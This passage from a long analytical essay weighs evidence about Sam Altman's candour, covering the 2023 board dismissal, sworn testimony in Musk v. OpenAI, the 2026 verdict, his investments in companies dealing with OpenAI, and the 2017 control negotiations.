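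OpenAI's other key phrase, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", is compatible with the claim that the board was not told the truth. Suppose the bakery directors discover that Ruth lied to them about the oven. They could dismiss her, or they could keep her, cut her pay and arrange for the inspector to write to them directly, perhaps because nobody else can run the bakery. The lie gives them a good reason to remove her but doesn't force them to. This is consistent with WilmerHale's conclusion that the old board acted within its discretion, which means the directors were allowed to dismiss Altman but not obliged to.

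The phrase is still some evidence in Altman's favour. If the lawyers had found that he lied repeatedly and deliberately about important matters, they might well have told the committee that he could not stay, and the summary reports no such advice. But OpenAI chose the summary's wording, and readers cannot compare it with anything the lawyers wrote. The phrase is stronger evidence against the charge that he lied in this way than against the milder claim that he often left his directors uninformed.

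### Two readings of the reversal

Altman's defenders can argue that the reversal refuted the finding. Almost the entire staff wanted him back, one director who had voted to remove him expressed regret, and a new board kept him after a law firm examined the matter. D'Angelo's support is perhaps their strongest evidence. He had voted for the dismissal, knew what the old board knew, and belonged to the three-member board that, in Taylor's words, "unanimously concluded" in March 2024 that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders.

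That vote, though, was about who should run OpenAI, and D'Angelo could have thought Altman both unreliable and the best available chief executive. The timing also weakens the argument, because the board agreed to Altman's return seventeen days before anyone hired WilmerHale and so could not have relied on the firm's work. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported that Toner and McCauley continued to stand by their decision to remove Altman. Nor did a court later decide whether the old board was right about him. The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not have to answer that question because it sided with OpenAI on a threshold issue in May 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

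The opposing view is that the reversal showed only who held power. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but Microsoft could hire the staff, which would have left the board with little to govern. This explains his quick return much better than any change in the evidence does, since no new evidence about his candour appeared in the four days between his dismissal and his return.

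"Only" goes too far. Altman did not get everything he might have wanted. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* pointed out that he and Brockman had lost their board seats while D'Angelo kept his. The directors also contributed to their own defeat by asking several hundred people to accept the loss of a successful chief executive on the basis of one vague sentence, without giving employees or investors an example to support it. A documented explanation might have persuaded some staff to wait, although Microsoft's offer would still have been open.

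The reversal is weak evidence about Altman's candour in either direction. Employees who had seen none of the evidence and feared for their company would probably have signed the letter whether or not he had been candid with his board, and his greater power does not make the directors' finding true.

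## Sworn testimony about Altman in Musk v. OpenAI

Until 2025, most people who had accused Altman of dishonesty had done so in interviews, private memos or conversations with reporters. Several of them then had to answer questions under oath in Musk v. OpenAI, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had said little in public about why they complained to the board.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a commercial business. Musk runs a competitor, xAI.

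Altman's honesty became a main theme of the three-week trial, even though Musk could have won without proving that Altman misled OpenAI's directors in 2023. This was partly because Altman was a witness, and American courts let lawyers attack the truthfulness of anyone who testifies. The Standard reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that OpenAI could not win if they did not believe Altman.

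### What an oath adds to a press account

A deposition is an interview under oath, usually before the trial, in which lawyers for both sides may ask questions and a court reporter records every word. Sutskever gave his in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. In the published pages of the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, both Molo and OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, question him. His own lawyer objects repeatedly and tells him not to answer some questions, including one about the value of his OpenAI shares. At the trial in Oakland, jurors watched recorded depositions by Murati, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, while Sutskever and Altman testified in person.

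These witnesses are named, unlike many of the sources in press accounts. A court can also compel testimony from people who would refuse to talk to a reporter, and witnesses who lie risk a perjury charge. Perhaps most usefully, opposing lawyers can cross-examine witnesses about how they know what they claim. Good reporters ask their sources the same question, but readers rarely see the answer.

Sworn testimony can still be second-hand. If Ruth's head baker swears that she lied about the oven, but knows this only from the cashier, his oath can support at most that the cashier told him so. A sincere mistake or a failure of memory is not perjury. Sutskever, for example, could not recall when the directors had asked him for evidence or exactly what they had said.

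Lawyers also choose their questions to help their clients. While cross-examining Altman, Molo named so many people and government bodies he believed Altman had lied to that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence", according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that Molo also tried to bring up the New Yorker investigation. Lawyers could not have cross-examined the investigation's anonymous sources.

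Most people learn about testimony from news reports, which can be wrong. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Murati had described Musk "creating chaos" among executives, but according to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times, she was describing Altman. Reuters is very probably right, because Murati complained to Altman about "chaos and churn" in a 2022 memo.

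### Sutskever's memo

On the first page of his 52-page memo to the independent directors, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that this was his view at the time and that he thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

Sutskever had already told the directors about his concerns when one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about removing Altman. Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

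Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Eddy took Sutskever through the memo section by section, asking where each claim came from and whether he had checked it. One claim was that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The directors were therefore reading a third-hand account of Altman's departure, and Paul Graham describes that departure quite differently.

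Sutskever replied "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not spoken to several of the people named in the memo. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. He had suggested several times in the memo that the directors might want to talk to particular colleagues, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had. The directors were partly responsible for this omission, because the memo identified possible witnesses they could have interviewed before voting.

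Sutskever did not withdraw the memo's claims. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He called second-hand knowledge an invitation to investigate further. He also said the board's process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Eddy asked whether he regarded that as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questioning was close to harassment, the lawyers argued, and Eddy moved on without getting an answer. An answer would have helped, because this was one of the few episodes in the memo that Sutskever could describe first-hand. Altman may have deceived one of the two men, changed his plans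 between conversations, or tried to please both without deciding anything.

Some complaints were not about honesty. For example, Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions that Dario Amodei had set while working at OpenAI, which is a complaint about indecision. Sutskever admitted that he did not know precisely what the conditions were.

Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever testified that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. In his deposition, he gave a slightly different account, saying that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year but had not planned it because most of the board was "obviously friendly" with Altman until several directors left. The difference matters because his file would be a better guide to Altman's conduct if he recorded incidents as they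 happened than if he decided that Altman should go and then looked for examples. He may have done both.

Sutskever testified that he signed the letter calling for Altman's return to try to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). His later regret is therefore little evidence of whether he still believed his accusations.

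Sutskever had a financial reason not to testify against Altman, since evidence that damaged OpenAI's chief executive could reduce the value of his own shares. At trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion, having declined to give a figure in the deposition, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. This makes his evidence against Altman somewhat more believable than similar evidence from Musk. But Sutskever now runs a rival AI company, and he has an interest in justifying a vote that nearly broke up OpenAI. His memory is also open to dispute. Toner has rejected his account of the brief merger talks with Anthropic, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI*.

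### Murati and the deployment safety board

Murati gave the most specific evidence of a false statement. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews new models before release. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No," according to TechYes' *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026).

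After speaking to Altman, she checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and then sent the model through the review. If she had relied on what Altman told her, the model might have missed a safety check. Eddy's questions to Sutskever about the same episode suggest the model was GPT-4 Turbo.

Murati heard Altman's statement herself and learned the legal department's position from Kwon. If she and Kwon were both right, the statement was false, but it was a lie only if Altman knew that when he made it. He could have misunderstood Kwon or mistaken a lawyer's tentative opinion for a decision. A dated message from Kwon to Altman about the department's position, sent before Altman spoke to Murati, would settle most of these questions.

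Sutskever's memo had a section on the episode, headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The section does not add a second witness's account, because Murati supplied every screenshot in it and Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. Sutskever at first believed he knew whether Altman had supported sending the model to the board, but after thinking about it later, he no longer believed he did.

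Murati complained more broadly that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She testified that he was sometimes deceptive with her and others, undermined her in her job, and set executives against one another. When a lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time before answering, "Not always."

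Her September 2022 memo supports part of this. She wrote it more than a year before the dismissal and titled it "Feedback from Mira to Sam (only Sam had access to this)". She complained that constant panic about projects, people and goals was producing chaos, and that OpenAI talked about focus while trying to do everything fast. Because she addressed the memo privately to Altman, she had no obvious reason to exaggerate for an audience. The passages The Standard quoted describe disorganised leadership but contain no accusation of lying.

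Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. After the board dismissed him, she pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully because she feared the company would fall apart. Altman texted her during those days to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

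This is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". He also thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, though he did not clearly remember doing so. She may have listened to his plans without agreeing, or changed her mind when she saw the consequences. Either way, she seems to have believed that Altman was not always honest and that OpenAI was still better off with him.

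Murati also has a competing interest, because she now runs her own AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she limited her criticism to Altman's management and said she had wanted him to stay, which one would not expect from a rival trying to do as much damage as possible.

### Toner and McCauley

The two former directors knew firsthand what the board had considered and why it voted as it did. Toner testified that Sutskever's decision to confide in her had been a starting point. "A phrase we used was 'a pattern of behavior,' so no one single cause," she said. The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight.

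This helps explain why the directors gave no example in November 2023. If no single incident had decided the matter, any one they published might have looked too small to justify dismissing a chief executive. But the pattern was only as reliable as the accounts of the incidents, and many of those accounts had reached the directors through Sutskever and Murati.

McCauley divided the directors' worries into "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. She described repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior" and said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Piedmont Exedra reported that she seemed nervous and sometimes spoke haltingly, which may only reflect the discomfort of a deposition.

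McCauley's most widely reported phrase was "toxic culture of lying", which Atkins (2026) used in the headline *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that the board was hearing about such a culture, in which others copied Altman's behaviour. She was not an employee, so this part of her evidence was second-hand.

Sutskever's deposition complicates Toner's complaint that Altman misled another director to get her off the board. Sutskever considered the research paper in which she praised Anthropic "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed her possible removal with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman could therefore have truthfully said that at least one director was open to her leaving. That would not excuse him if, as alleged, he misrepresented McCauley's view. Sutskever might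 have been able to clarify what Altman told him, but he said he did not remember the specifics of their conversation.

### Altman's answers and his defenders

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo first asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so." When Molo asked whether that meant he didn't know, Altman changed his original answer to yes, according to Harrison Dupré's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*.

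Molo then asked Altman whether he always told the truth. Altman replied, "I'm sure there are some times in my ..." (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Nearly anyone under oath would have to give a similar answer, so it is hardly evidence of unusual dishonesty. When Molo asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that, which acknowledged the accusation without accepting it.

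In the most relevant exchange, Molo asked whether Altman had misled people in his business dealings, and Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo pointed out that this was not what he had asked and repeated the question. "I do not think so," Altman said, according to Hairsine (2026), in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. This was a cautious denial, but a careful witness with nothing to hide might also avoid a flat "no" because it would invite Molo to look for a counterexample.

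Altman also said he doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason for dismissing him, and pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. But according to OpenAI's own summary of the WilmerHale review, the law firm concluded that the board's statement accurately gave its reasons.

Molo also asked whether Altman told people what they wanted to hear, whether or not it was true. In one relevant text exchange, Musk complained to Altman that Microsoft's $10 billion investment was a "bait and switch", and Altman replied, "I agree it feels bad." Altman testified that he was simply trying to calm Musk down. This does not prove he lied, since he may have meant that it felt bad. But colleagues who took such soothing replies literally could easily come away with conflicting impressions of what he thought.

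Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that in all his direct experience, he felt Altman had "been honest with me". Achiam works for the company, but he had recently criticised some of its legal tactics in public, as thezvi noted, so he does not simply defend whatever OpenAI does. His testimony counts against the idea that Altman lies to everyone. It counts less against Murati's allegation that Altman told different people different things, because Altman may have been honest with Achiam but not with others.

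Speaking to reporters, not under oath, OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's team of using "character assassination" in place of evidence for their claims. He had a point, because whether Altman misled Murati about a safety review in 2023 had little to do with whether he and Brockman had misused Musk's donations years earlier. Molo told the jury that eight witnesses had described Altman as misleading or lying to people, but one of them was Musk, and Sutskever's evidence overlapped heavily with Murati's. The lawyer's charge does not make the testimony false, however, and some of the witnesses had no evident wish to help Musk.

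OpenAI's lawyers also reminded the jury that the vast majority of employees had signed the letter asking for Altman's return, though few had seen the directors' evidence.

The table sets out the main claims about Altman's honesty.

| Claim | Witness | First-hand? | Supporting document | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman wrongly said that lawyers had exempted a model from safety review | Murati | Yes for his words; the lawyers' view came from Kwon | Murati's screenshots in Sutskever's memo | Altman rejected testimony depicting him as dishonest |
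| Altman told different people opposite things | Murati and Sutskever | Yes, for conversations they took part in | Murati's 2022 memo supports the complaint of chaos, but not of lying | Achiam found him honest in their own dealings |
| Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" | Sutskever | Partly; much of it came from Murati | The 52-page memo | Sutskever conceded that he had not checked several claims |
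| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Sutskever | No; Lightcap told Murati, who told Sutskever | The same memo | Altman denies that Y Combinator fired him |
| The board acted on a pattern involving honesty and resistance to oversight | Toner and McCauley | Yes for the board's reasons; only partly for the incidents | The board's November 2023 statement | Altman doubts that this was the full reason |
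| OpenAI had a "toxic culture of lying" | McCauley | No; the board heard about it from others | None reported | Altman said he had not heard her testimony |

### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding. Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day.

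The statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits*. Musk filed this case in August 2024, so the cutoffs were roughly August 2021 and August 2022, respectively. The jurors had to decide whether his claims had arisen before those dates, which they could do without deciding whether they believed Altman about anything else.

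The jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Nobody ruled on Altman's honesty, so the claims against him remain allegations. Even a full verdict might not have changed that. If the case had continued, the jury and judge would have considered whether OpenAI's founders misused Musk's donations and broke promises to him, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* (2026). They would not have had to decide whether Altman lied to Murati or to the board.

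Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", although the jurors never decided whether they were true. Musk correctly pointed out that the court had not ruled on the merits, but then wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, a claim the court left undecided.

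Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He may struggle to win there. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the date the time limit expired was a question of fact, on which appeals courts usually defer to the trial court. She also said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", as quoted in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

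As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on an appeal, and it is unclear whether Musk has filed one. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) covers a notice of appeal in a separate case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of taking its trade secrets.

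## Altman's investments and what he disclosed

Much of the testimony against Altman concerned private conversations, which the witnesses often remembered differently. His investments are easier to check, because share registers, contracts and board minutes record who owned what, who approved a deal and when. Disclosure, which here means telling the directors about a private interest before they decide, is therefore the easiest part of candour to check from records, although the public has seen only some of them.

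### How a chief executive without shares can have a conflict

A leader has a conflict of interest when their private gain may be at odds with their duty to the company. A leader can have one without doing anything wrong.

Suppose Ruth owns no part of the bakery she runs but owns a third of the mill that sells it flour. If the bakery overpays the mill by $30,000, Ruth's share of the mill's gain is $10,000, and the bakery's loss costs her nothing. If she also owned a third of the bakery, her $10,000 share of its loss would cancel her gain. Owning no shares in the company one runs therefore removes a reason to avoid overpaying, even though it may look unselfish.

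Altman holds no direct shares in OpenAI and has large stakes in companies that deal with it. In September 2024, he and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a meeting that investors were concerned about his lack of equity, according to Fortune (2024). Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said at the time that the board had discussed granting Altman equity but not specific figures.

Companies usually manage conflicts through disclosure and recusal. If Ruth tells her directors about the mill, they can give her advice less weight and get a price from another supplier. If she recuses herself, she leaves the decision to people with no stake in it. Recusal depends on disclosure, because the directors can't ask Ruth to step aside if they don't know about the mill. Recusal can also be partial. Ruth might propose the purchase, praise the mill and negotiate the contract, then stay out of only the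 final vote, and she would still have considerable influence.

### The holdings

While cross-examining Altman on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, displayed a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were together worth more than $2 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table gives the values Reuters took from the list, and the price Altman paid where GeekWire or Fortune (2024) reported it.

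| Company | Value on 31 December 2025 | Reported cost | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | $375 million in 2021 | Agreements in 2024 and March 2026 |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Not reported | A deal on unreported terms |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-ageing drugs) | $258 million | $180 million | A deal on unreported terms |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | Not reported | A $10 billion computing deal |
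| Reddit (message boards) | None; he had sold his stake | Not reported | A $200 million data deal in 2024 |

Reuters gave no values for the other four, which were Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio. The rocket maker Stoke Space was not on the list. GeekWire, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman had invested in Stoke through his family office and had approached the company in the summer of 2025 about working with OpenAI on data centres in space. GeekWire did not say how much he had invested.

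Published figures differ partly because some give what the stakes cost and others estimate what they are worth. Helion, Stripe and Retro are private companies, so their shares have no daily market price and any "fair market value" is an estimate. Helion's is especially uncertain because the company has no revenue. Rounding accounts for smaller differences, such as GeekWire's $1.65 billion for the Helion stake.

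The size of a company's deal with OpenAI is a poor guide to the size of Altman's conflict of interest. Cerebras had by far the largest contract in the table, but Altman's $3.2 million stake in the company is trivial compared with his other holdings. He has much more to gain from the success of Helion, which has sold OpenAI nothing so far.

Some of these interests were public long before the trial. Altman discussed his investments in Helion and Retro with MIT Technology Review in 2023, and Fortune reported in early 2024 that entities affiliated with him owned 8.7% of Reddit. That makes it hard to argue that he hid them from the public. But his duty was to the directors, and discussing a stake in a magazine interview doesn't replace telling them about it when a related deal comes before them.

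### Helion from 2015 to 2026

Altman was friends with Helion's founders, recruited the company into Y Combinator, invested in it and became its chairman in 2015. In 2021 he provided $375 million of its $500 million funding round. He now owns about a third of the company.

Altman testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and that he vouched for it as a good deal. In 2024 the two companies signed an agreement about future energy supplies. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. He said the agreement gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later, and that OpenAI had never bought or received any. In March 2026 he left Helion's board while the companies explored a larger arrangement. He said he knew they had made a second agreement that month but did not know its details.

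When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman replied that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. Under that definition, he could have started the discussions and recommended the partner and still have recused himself as he said. He also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, work he did while chairing an energy company. Neither Reuters nor GeekWire identifies who decided for OpenAI in his place.

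The Wall Street Journal reported a much bigger proposal in April 2026. According to passages quoted in a letter that the House Oversight Committee (2026) later sent to Altman, he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. If Altman still owned about 30% of Helion after such a deal, his stake would have been worth more than $10 billion, a paper gain of over $8 billion that he could not easily have turned into cash.

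The Journal also reported that some employees were "unnerved" by the proposal and stayed out of a Slack channel about it because they feared their comments might end up in court. Their reported fear was about litigation, so it doesn't show that Altman pressured anyone. But it does suggest a weakness in recusal, because employees who assess a deal know what their chief executive owns and who proposed it, even if he takes no part in the discussion.

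Whoever takes over the decision also needs to be free of the conflict. According to the House committee's letter, trial evidence showed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held stakes in two Altman-backed startups and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The letter does not claim that Brockman stood in for Altman on a deal with either startup, but if he did, OpenAI would have replaced one executive who had a financial interest in the deal with another.

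Altman denies self-dealing. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal and had left the board so that the companies could explore partnerships.

Altman used the word "recusal" even more loosely about the Reddit deal. His holdings were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public in March 2024, and two months later OpenAI announced a deal to use Reddit's content. Altman took part in the negotiations. He said the two companies reached the deal through mediation, after a threat to sue, and that OpenAI's directors wanted him involved because nobody else knew the background as well. The board was to approve any final terms, and other people were in the room with him. "This was a well-discussed standard corporate recusal," he testified. If his account is accurate, the directors knew about his stake and chose to involve him anyway, which counts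 in favour of his candour. But most people would not say that someone who negotiated a deal had recused himself from it.

### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

On 16 May 2023, Altman testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee that was considering how to regulate AI. Senator John Kennedy asked him whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered, "No. I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," according to *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Kennedy asked, "Really?" and Altman said, "Yes."

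Three years later, Molo said Altman had not told the Senate about his interest in OpenAI through a Y Combinator fund. Altman acknowledged the interest, which he held as a limited partner, an investor who puts in money but does not choose what the fund buys. "I didn't mention it in that testimony," he said, but he thought it was well understood "what it means to be a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether he had thought Kennedy was a very sophisticated investor. TechCrunch reported the exchange, and AIChief's *Sam Altman* reposted the report in reworded form.

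Altman's statement to the Senate was true if "equity" meant shares he held directly. But Kennedy had asked about money, and the answer implied that Altman had no financial stake in the company at all. If Altman wanted Kennedy to think that, the statement was true but misleading. Molo was right that a senator could not be expected to infer the exception for venture funds.

There are reasons to doubt that Altman meant to conceal anything. The exchange was short and light-hearted, and he may have been thinking only of his pay. Rude Vulture quoted a deposition in which one witness recalled that the Y Combinator interest had been on OpenAI's website "for as long as I can remember". The witness could not recall when the board first learned of it. Gruber quoted Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman at the hearing, as writing in December 2023 that the no-equity claim was "only half the truth".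 Altman's interest was therefore open to public criticism well before Musk's lawyer raised it.

The size of each interest also matters. Y Combinator's total stake in OpenAI may be about 0.6%, and Altman's part of it could be small. His interest in Helion was probably worth much more to him, and by the time of the hearing he had already asked OpenAI's board to consider working with Helion. But Kennedy asked about Altman's salary only in passing and didn't ask about suppliers, so answering him did not commit Altman to listing all his investments.

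Altman's lawyers called the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. That description is unfair on this point, because Altman conceded that he had the interest and had left it out. But Molo did not establish that Altman intended to mislead. Notes from Altman's preparation for the hearing might help determine whether he did, particularly if someone had advised him to mention the fund.

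### The Republican letters and Taylor's answer

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, in the middle of the trial. Comer said the committee was investigating whether executives could use a nonprofit's money to inflate the value of companies they had invested in. He asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies and for records of the audit committee that its board set up after Altman's return to review such conflicts. He also asked for a briefing from a responsible OpenAI officer, and set a deadline of 22 May for all three requests. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Comer had demanded testimony from Altman himself, but the letter contains no such demand.

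Comer also quoted the Journal's report that the old board had known little about Altman's investments and so could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. If that is right, it is the most serious disclosure failure in the letter. Comer presented it as the reason for the 2023 dismissal, which goes further than the sworn testimony of Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who described a broader pattern of behaviour. The Rude Vulture deposition gives the claim some support. The witness said the directors learned that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund only after Adam D'Angelo began asking about it.

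On 12 May, the day Altman testified, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share offerings. Early reports, including The Decoder's, counted six signatories. The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest" and asked for especially strict scrutiny of OpenAI's filings, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They also argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" once OpenAI's shares entered pooled investments, as Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported. The SEC declined to comment.

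The timing helped Musk, whose lawyer was making the same accusations in court that week. Comer's letter does not name Musk, and neither its timing nor the senders' political party proves that he was involved. The officials also had a legitimate interest, because pension funds lose money on bad related-party deals whichever political party complains. Still, politicians choose their targets, and the letters add little evidence of their own. Comer relied heavily on the Journal's reporting and on the trial, so his letter is not independent evidence of anything Altman did, and the accusation of self-dealing remains unproven.

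Taylor testified under oath about Altman, "He's been forthright with me and the other board members," as quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). According to The Standard, Taylor added that Altman had sent a note detailing his conflicts before the board updated its conflicts policy. This is first-hand evidence that Altman disclosed interests to the new board, but like Taylor's earlier praise of Altman, it covers only the period since late 2023. A director also can't easily know whether such a note is complete. Someone with both the note and the list from the trial could quickly compare them.

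### What the offering papers could settle

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially with the SEC for a public offering, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) predicted that the filing would bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio, but investors cannot read a confidential filing. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that Altman in September called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". By 1 December OpenAI expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

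OpenAI will have to publish a prospectus before it can market the shares. SEC rules require a company to describe transactions above $120,000 in which an executive has a direct or indirect material interest, and to explain how it reviews them. A thorough prospectus could therefore show the terms of the Helion agreements, the size of Altman's interest and how OpenAI approves such deals. If it included a substantial interest that was missing from his note to the board, Taylor's testimony would look much weaker. If it matched the note, it would support the claim that Altman has been open with the present board.

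The rules ordinarily cover about three years, so a prospectus published in 2027 would probably start with 2024 and omit the late 2022 conversation in which Altman recommended Helion to the old board. Minutes showing that he disclosed his stake before recommending the company would be strong evidence in his favour. If the minutes didn't record a disclosure, that wouldn't prove he concealed the stake, because the directors might already have known about it or the minute-taker might have left his statement out.

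Even a complete list of Altman's holdings would reveal little about his honesty in other matters, and it could not show whether he told Mira Murati the truth about a safety review. Securities lawyers will check the prospectus line by line, and a company that leaves out something important risks lawsuits from its shareholders, so even a dishonest chief executive would have good reason to disclose everything in it. An omission could also be an honest mistake, because someone with hundreds of investments might forget a small fund.

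## Who sought control of the AI companies, in their own documents

What a leader and his colleagues wrote before they fell out is better evidence of how much power he once wanted, and why, than a prospectus, which can show what he owns. Most of the public documents of this kind come from OpenAI in 2017, because emails, text messages and a private journal came out in Musk's lawsuit.

### What the documents can establish

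The negotiators wrote their messages in September 2017, before anyone knew that investors would value OpenAI at $852 billion or that Musk would found a competitor. Hindsight therefore could not affect the messages, as it can affect testimony from 2026. But people write emails to persuade their recipients, and the litigants chose which ones to publish.

Both sides trimmed quotations in their own favour. OpenAI (2024) introduced one of Musk's emails by quoting his expectation that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The introduction left out the words that followed, "but this will change quickly", although OpenAI printed the whole email underneath.

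Musk's lawyers told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces notes of the call, in which Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and is also some form of for-profit company. These notes make it hard to argue that Musk opposed any move away from a pure nonprofit.

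Published copies also differ in small ways. A text message described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60% of the shares. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the web forum LessWrong, attributes it to Greg Brockman, while OpenAI attributes it to Shivon Zilis, then Musk's liaison with the company. The demand is not in doubt, because Musk has testified that he initially sought a majority.

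### Musk's terms

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders believed they would need billions of dollars to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman wrote that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". In August an OpenAI system beat leading human players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk called the win the "triggering event" for the next step.

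On 28 August, Zilis sent Musk a summary of what Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had told her. They could accept one person having control for the first two or three years, but wanted an ironclad agreement that nobody would have absolute control of AGI after that. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that she should encourage them to start their own company.

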